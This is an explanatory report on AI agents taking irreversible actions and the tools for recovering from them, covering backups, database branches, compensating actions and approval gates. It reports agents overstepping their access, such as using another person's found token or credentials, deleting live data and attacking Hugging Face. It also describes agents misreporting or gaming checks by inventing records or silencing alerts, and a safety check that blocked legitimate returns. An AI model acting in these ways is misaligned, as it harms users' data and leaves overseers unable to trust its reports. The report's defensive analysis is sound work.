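Anthropic has found similar overreach in its own models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an agent that lacked a GitHub login, so it used a token it had found and had identified as somebody else's. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's examples, Sol copied stored credentials from one machine to another to keep a job running. Anthropic's cases don't provide a rate to compare with OpenAI's.

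In a separate study of agent use published that month, Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent reads a file, runs a command or sends a message. Claude judged that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure is useful because it comes from real use instead of a constructed test, but it does not measure how often agents cause harm. Most irreversible actions are ones the user wants. People ask agents to send emails, and a correct email to the right customer is harmless even though it cannot be unsent.

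The figure could also omit some irreversible harm, because a model rating one call often has no information about whether a usable backup exists or how long it will last. The study covers only Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic's 0.8% is far below the 57% in Waghmare and Sufi's registry because it covers everything agents did, including reading files, while the 57% covers only tools that change something and rates them by the worst they could do.

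To turn the 0.8% into a rate of harm, one would need to know how many of those actions the user would have rejected. If it were one in 80, for instance, the rate would be

$$0.008 \times \tfrac{1}{80} = 0.0001,$$

or one harmful action in 10,000. Nobody has published the real share, so this is only an illustration.

### A low rate over a long task

One in 10,000 is a reassuring figure for a single action, but over a long task such risks compound, as they do in Plaut and colleagues' model. If each action has a probability $p$ of causing irreversible harm and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action among $n$ is

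$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 5{,}000$, this comes to about 39%. With $p = 0.00001$, it would be about 5%. These rates are again illustrative. OpenAI's severity ratings can't provide a real rate, because they cover more than irreversible harm and don't count individual actions.

Independence is also an assumption, and probably a poor one, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may take ten harmful actions in a row. If all harm came in runs of ten, the same average rate would affect only about 5% of tasks instead of 39%, but each affected task would suffer ten harmful actions. In either case, the expected total over 1,000 tasks of 5,000 actions each is 500 harmful actions.

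By the same calculation, agents can become safer per action without their users becoming safer. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harm to one in 20,000 actions. The chance of harm on a task of 5,000 actions falls from 39% to about 22%. If users then trust the model with tasks twice as long, the chance returns to 39%. If more firms also adopt it, the number of harms before a fix rises.

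## Which deployment settings allow recovery

The damage from a harmful action depends on where the agent is working. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace for running code, wastes a few minutes. If it does the same with administrator access to a company's servers, it may destroy the only copy of the customer records.

The table compares seven common settings. The time limits for production databases are Replit's, and the limit for deleted volumes is Railway's. Other companies set different limits.

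| Setting | What people can restore | Who can do it | For how long | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled code sandbox | Every committed version of the files | The agent, or any programmer with access | While a copy of the repository survives | Edits that nobody had committed |
| Development database | The state at a checkpoint, or the test data from a set-up script | The developer | While the checkpoint or script survives | Test data added since |
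| Production database with point-in-time recovery | The data at any moment in the stored history | People with permission to edit the database | 7 days by default, with choices from 6 hours to 28 days | Changes made after the chosen moment, unless somebody merges them back in |
| Administrator access to infrastructure | Whatever survives in copies that the account can't delete | Often only the hosting company | 48 hours for a deleted volume, otherwise uncertain | Everything, if the account controlled every copy |
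| Outgoing messages | Messages still waiting in a queue | The sender | Until delivery, often a few seconds | Whatever recipients have read or acted on |
| Payments | The money, through a refund or reversal | A bank, the recipient or the agent's developer | From no time at all to about 120 days, depending on the method | Money that a thief has moved on |
| Tests with live internet access | The developer's own test machines | The developer, while outsiders repair their own systems | No fixed limit for rebuilding machines, and no period for recalling copied data | Secrets and data that the agent copied or published |

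Recovery gets harder down the table, mostly because more of the effects reach people and systems that the owner doesn't control. Even in the first row, recovery can fail if the only copy of the repository is on the disk where the agent works. The developer whose agent deleted 48,218 files lost his Git history too.

An agent's real setting depends on the most powerful access it can find. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, where a mistake should have done little harm, but the token it found gave it administrator access to live volumes. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they had a route to the internet. Before relying on a row of the table, a firm should search the agent's machine for stray keys and try to connect to the internet from it.

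### Snapshots and branches

Saving a full copy of a large database as a snapshot can take hours and doubles the storage, so few firms would do it before every risky step. A technique called copy-on-write cuts the time and storage enough to make this practical.

The database stores data in small blocks called pages. A new branch behaves like a separate copy of the database but starts as a pointer to those pages as they stood at a chosen moment. When somebody changes a page on the branch, the system writes a new version and leaves the original alone. If an agent changes 1,000 eight-kilobyte pages in a 100-gigabyte database, the branch takes up only about eight extra megabytes.

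Replit's rollback feature works this way, using databases from a company called Neon. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, gives Neon's own account of what happens when a user previews a checkpoint from three days earlier:

1. Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of the checkpoint.
2. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch. The preview connects to it, so the user can click around and change records without affecting the current database.
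3. Replit loads the code from the checkpoint, along with the agent's memory from that time.

If the user then decides to roll back, the branch replaces the current database. Replit launched this feature in May 2025, two months before its agent deleted Lemkin's contacts, and it probably restored them. Soto had listed a dropped table among the accidents the feature could reverse.

A firm can also have the agent work only on a branch from the start. The ordering firm's agent could fill in the missing phone numbers there while an employee compares the result with the live records. If the numbers are invented, the firm deletes the branch without its customers noticing.

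The risk returns when the firm wants to keep the agent's work. Replacing the live database with the branch would erase every order placed since the branch was created. The usual solution is to write the approved change as a script, test it on a fresh branch and run it on the live database. That last step can still go wrong, but the firm knows when the script will run and can save the old values first.

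A branch of a live database contains real customers' details, so an agent that can't damage the original can still leak them. A development database filled with invented customers avoids this. A branch also shares its unchanged pages with the original, so anything that destroys the underlying storage destroys both. A firm needs a backup stored elsewhere to recover from that.

### Replit's current tools

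Replit's separate development and production databases have different recovery tools. According to Replit, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database, so undoing a failed experiment doesn't erase a day of live orders. However, an owner who has read about Lemkin could mistakenly expect the rollback button to restore customers' records.

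The rules for rolling back the development database have also varied. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, an older help page, says that a rollback restores the database only if the user ticks a box, whereas the newer instructions say it restores the code and the development database together. The confirmation dialog lists what the rollback will change, so users can check it before proceeding. A user who goes back too far can return to a later checkpoint, at least until new changes start a new history.

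Replit turns on point-in-time recovery when it creates a production database. By default, the history covers seven days, and the owner can restore the data to any second in that period. On every plan, the owner can shorten the history to as little as six hours or disable it. Extending it to 28 days requires a Pro, Teams or Enterprise plan, and downgrading to the Core plan limits it to seven days again.

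Replit charges for the extra storage a longer history takes, so owners have a reason to choose a short one. A usable copy has to last until someone notices the damage and responds, so six hours is enough only for an app that somebody is always watching. If an agent deletes the orders at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a six-hour history no longer contains them after midnight.

The restore can also cause losses. It replaces the live data with older data, and afterwards the owner can restore only to a still earlier time. Suppose an agent deletes the orders at 14:03, and the owner means to enter 14:02 but types 04:02. The restore removes ten more hours of orders, and the owner can't recover them by then choosing 14:02. Even a restore to the right time removes any orders placed after it, so the owner should export those first.

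Restoring the data also doesn't change the app's code. If the agent published code that deletes orders every night, it will delete the restored orders the next night. To return both the data and the code to the same moment, the owner has to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish it again.

Paying customers can add daily backups, which don't depend on the point-in-time history. Replit takes one full copy near midnight and keeps it for seven days on Core, or up to 28 days on more expensive plans. If an agent deletes the records at 11 p.m., the newest backup is missing almost a day's work. Restoring from a backup is easier to undo because Replit keeps the replaced data, though the owner needs support staff to get it back.

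Neither method can restore data from more than 28 days ago. A club secretary who opens the membership list on the first of each month might discover an agent's mistake 31 days after it happened, when every copy on Replit contains it. Downloading the list each time she opens it would protect her better.

Replit lets anyone who can edit the database restore it, including collaborators, so recovery no longer depends on finding one particular person. Members with read-only access can't restore it, so a small firm should check that someone with edit access will be available at weekends.

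### The Gemini CLI file loss

In the same month as the Replit deletion, another agent tried to repair its own damage without knowing what state the files were in. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the case to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google command-line agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was in and move the contents into a new subfolder.

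WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) explains what went wrong, based on Gupta's analysis. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and began moving the files there one by one. When the destination of a Windows `move` command doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name. The first file therefore got the name meant for the folder. Each later file got the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file was left.

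The agent made one check, which Vanlightly describes in *Remediation*. It listed the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage of the job complete. But that folder would have been empty whether or not the files had arrived safely. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem, and if the agent had done so before moving anything, Gupta would have lost nothing.

When Gupta asked it to undo the move, the agent searched for his files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be bad at repairing their own damage, because the mistake that caused the damage also misleads the repair. In this case, even an agent that understood its mistake could not have recovered the files, because their old contents were gone and it had saved no copy, but it could have kept Gupta from wasting time on the search.

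The agent finally told Gupta that the loss was irreversible. Replit's agent had told Lemkin the same thing just as firmly, but his loss could be reversed. An owner can't tell from the agent's answer whether recovery is possible, and should check the platform's own recovery tools before giving up.

Another reason not to leave recovery to the agent is that it can game its score by inventing the missing records, if the score depends on whether they come back. For example, an agent asked to restore the records of 1,206 executives could make up plausible names.

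Agents should still have a role in recovery, because they can search logs and compare thousands of records faster than a tired engineer. A sensible division is to let the agent find the right backup copy and propose the repair, but store the copy where the agent can't change it. A separate program can then check the restored records against totals and samples saved before the accident.

Vanlightly suggests borrowing several methods from databases and file systems, including journals that record each operation before it happens and storage that keeps old versions. In Gupta's case, a journal of the agent's commands would have shown how the files disappeared, but only storage that kept the old contents could have restored them.

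### Copies and delays the agent can't cancel

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. PocketOS and Grigorev got their data back only because their hosting companies had copies that the agents couldn't access with their credentials.

A firm can keep backups that its agent can't delete, without relying on its host to do so. It opens a separate storage account whose login isn't on any machine the agent uses. Every night, a backup program running in that account copies the live database. The firm sets the storage to block deletion of each copy for, say, 60 days, even by the account's administrator. An agent with full control of the live system can then destroy the live database but not the saved copies.

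An AI agent can spoil new backups by altering the live records, so the firm has to keep older copies as well. The firm also has to protect the backup program's login, because anyone who finds it can read the whole database.

The firm should test these safeguards before it needs them. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials, try to delete a backup and confirm that the attempt fails. She should then restore a backup to a spare machine to check that it works. Mastiff, the producer of the postponed Swedish reality show, didn't discover that its backup had failed until it needed the files.

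Delayed deletion offers similar protection with less work. When a deletion request arrives, the system takes the data out of use but doesn't erase it until a delay ends, and the owner can cancel the request before then. It helps if the data disappears from the live system immediately, because software that still needs it then breaks visibly and somebody investigates while the data still exists.

Delayed deletion protects data only if the agent can't shorten or skip the delay. Railway's programming interface once allowed agents to do so. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces every phone number with a made-up one, no delay begins because nothing has been deleted.

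A queue applies the same principle to messages. The "undo send" feature in some email programs holds a message for a few seconds before sending it. A firm could hold its agent's messages for an hour, except those to customers waiting for a password reset.

### Undoing a task with several steps

Some tasks change several systems in turn, and no single snapshot covers them all. Suppose the ordering firm's agent reserves stock, charges a customer's card and then fails to find a courier. Restoring the firm's database would release the stock but not refund the customer. The firm has to compensate for each step separately, an approach database researchers developed in the 1980s.

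Kang and colleagues describe two recent systems that apply this approach to AI agents. One of them, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for every step while planning the task. For the order, it would pair the reservation with a release and the charge with a refund. If the courier booking failed, it would run the prepared actions in reverse order, refunding the card first and then releasing the stock. This sequence matters when later steps depend on earlier ones.

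The other system, STRATUS, repairs faults in cloud services. It makes a limited group of changes at a time, saves a checkpoint for each group and keeps a list of its actions. It then uses a single number for the severity of the fault to decide whether to keep the changes. If they have made matters worse, a separate undo agent reverses them by working back through the list. A bad repair should last only as long as one group of changes.

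Preparing compensating actions in advance is better than improvising them after an accident, as Gemini CLI had to. But SagaLLM uses a language model to write these actions, and the model can get them wrong. A refund can also fail, or arrive after the customer has missed a rent payment.

Gaming is a bigger problem because SagaLLM and STRATUS start undoing actions only when they detect a failure. If an agent records a courier booking that it never made, SagaLLM has no reported failure to respond to. If STRATUS measured severity by counting alerts, an agent could appear to have repaired a fault by switching off the alerts. Both systems are best suited to failures that the agent doesn't hide. To handle gaming as well, they need evidence of failure from a source that the agent can't influence, such as the courier company's own record of the booking.

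Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do outside their own software. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, while only 27 involve some kind of rollback. Those 27 include work on much easier problems than reversing a payment, such as correcting an agent's memory or compensating for a half-finished task. The survey gives no separate figure for undoing effects on the outside world, but describes such work as even rarer.

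The survey suggests that researchers have put much more effort into helping agents remember and act than into reversing what agents do. Popular tests of agents encourage this, because they check whether an action was right and give no credit for being able to undo a wrong one. The survey doesn't show that few companies have backups, since it covers research on agents that keep information between tasks. Ordinary databases had recovery tools long before such agents existed.

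An agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat a payment or resend an email. Keeping a record of payments outside the checkpoint allows the payment software to answer a repeated request with the old receipt instead of sending more money. But the restored agent may word its request slightly differently, and software that compares the exact text will treat it as a new payment. Matching on the invoice number would avoid this.

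### Asking a person first

When nobody can undo an action, the only protection left is to stop it beforehand. Many agent products have an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person approves or rejects the action. These gates are useful for messages, payments and disclosures, but they take up people's time.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often such a gate would interrupt people by replaying recorded work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of simulated tasks, including customer service for an airline and a shop. Their session guard prompts a person before any action in the three classes hardest to restore, R2 to R4. Once the agent has read any data, the guard also prompts a person before the agent contacts an outside address that the firm hasn't approved.

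In 1,209 runs without an attacker, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. These requests would have covered 22% of the agent's tool calls. Of the 770 runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. One person using one agent could probably tolerate this, but a firm running 10,000 such tasks a day would have to answer nearly 16,000 requests daily.

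Rules that ask less often would have missed more harmful actions. In 29 runs with planted hostile instructions, the researchers could identify the harmful action, and the session guard would have asked about it every time. A simpler rule that asks before every change would have asked nearly as often in ordinary runs (1,895 times) but covered only 18 of the 29 harmful actions. A rule limited to severe actions would have cut the requests to 1,087 but covered only nine.

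The guard's advantage in the other 11 cases came entirely from treating web page visits as possible leaks, since an agent can send data out in a web address. These cases also involved attackers, so they don't show how well the guard would catch an agent that games its task without an attacker's influence.

Backups would hardly have reduced the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy before the agent added text to a private file, so that the edit could be undone and the agent didn't need to ask. In the ordinary runs, this eliminated only one of 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded actions were edits of that kind. Backups should help much more in a coding job, where an agent mostly edits files.

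### Do people read what they approve?

One objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the requests. A reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless actions will probably approve the next one too. If they read only one request in five properly, they will stop about one harmful action in five, and the records will show that a human approved the other four. The replay can't test this because no person answered its requests.

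Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not have enough information to judge it. The PocketOS agent set out to delete a volume that it had apparently misidentified as part of staging. A user who saw only the volume's identification code might have made the same mistake and approved the deletion. The request would have been much more useful if it had shown that the volume held the live bookings and that the newest separate backup was three months old.

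The platform should look up those facts itself rather than rely on the agent's description. An agent trying to finish its task has a reason to make the step sound routine, and a mistaken agent will repeat its mistake in the description.

A firm can also make approval less tiring by changing when people give it. For example, it could hold all its agent's payments until 4 p.m. and have an accountant review them as a list. She would notice two $4,000 payments to the same supplier, which she could easily miss if she approved them hours apart. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a spending budget for actions that people can compensate for. An agent with a $200 limit could then book and cancel train tickets without asking, and the firm would accept that it may lose up to $200.

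These changes answer the objection for payments and bookings, where people can wait a few hours or accept a small loss. They work less well when an agent must reply to customers immediately. The firm then has to choose between reviewing a sample of the replies afterwards and limiting what the agent may write about.

### How much usefulness restrictions remove

Restrictions can also remove much of an agent's value. An agent that needs approval for a fifth of its actions can't work unattended overnight, and one that isn't allowed to send messages or issue refunds isn't much use in customer service.

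Kang and colleagues gave six models simulated customer service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their safety check blocked any change that it couldn't find a good enough way to undo, without asking anybody. With this check, the average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and job, and stronger models often did worse. The score of one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in the shop job. The check had blocked it 150 times from processing a return and 103 times from making an exchange, which customers often want.

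Most of the weaker models improved at the airline job, but perhaps only because the check made them do less. In a separate comparison on one small model, a version that refused nearly every change helped about as much as the full system. Some airline requests break the company's rules, so refusing can be the right answer. The scores also don't measure harm, and the experiment can't show whether the models gained any safety in return for the lost usefulness.

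Refusing an action outright blocks more useful work than any other kind of restriction. If the check had required the customer to confirm the return, many of the 150 would presumably have gone through. For coding and data work, a firm can avoid most of this loss by letting the agent do anything on a branch and restricting only the release to the live system. The agent can then work all night without asking for approval, and an engineer reviews the result in the morning.

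The objection is much stronger in customer service, where refunds, bookings and messages are the job. A firm that blocks them has little reason to use an agent. It would do better to allow actions where money can put a mistake right, set a limit on each one and pay for the occasional mistake. It should be stricter about medical records and other private data.

Approval is least practical in tests of hacking ability. No staff could have read every command in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Such tests need a network that physically can't reach the internet, and developers need to confirm this before each test. The agents then can't read online documentation, so the results may understate what they could do with it. Developers can partly fix this by copying the documentation into the test network, which takes some work but doesn't put any outside company's data at risk.
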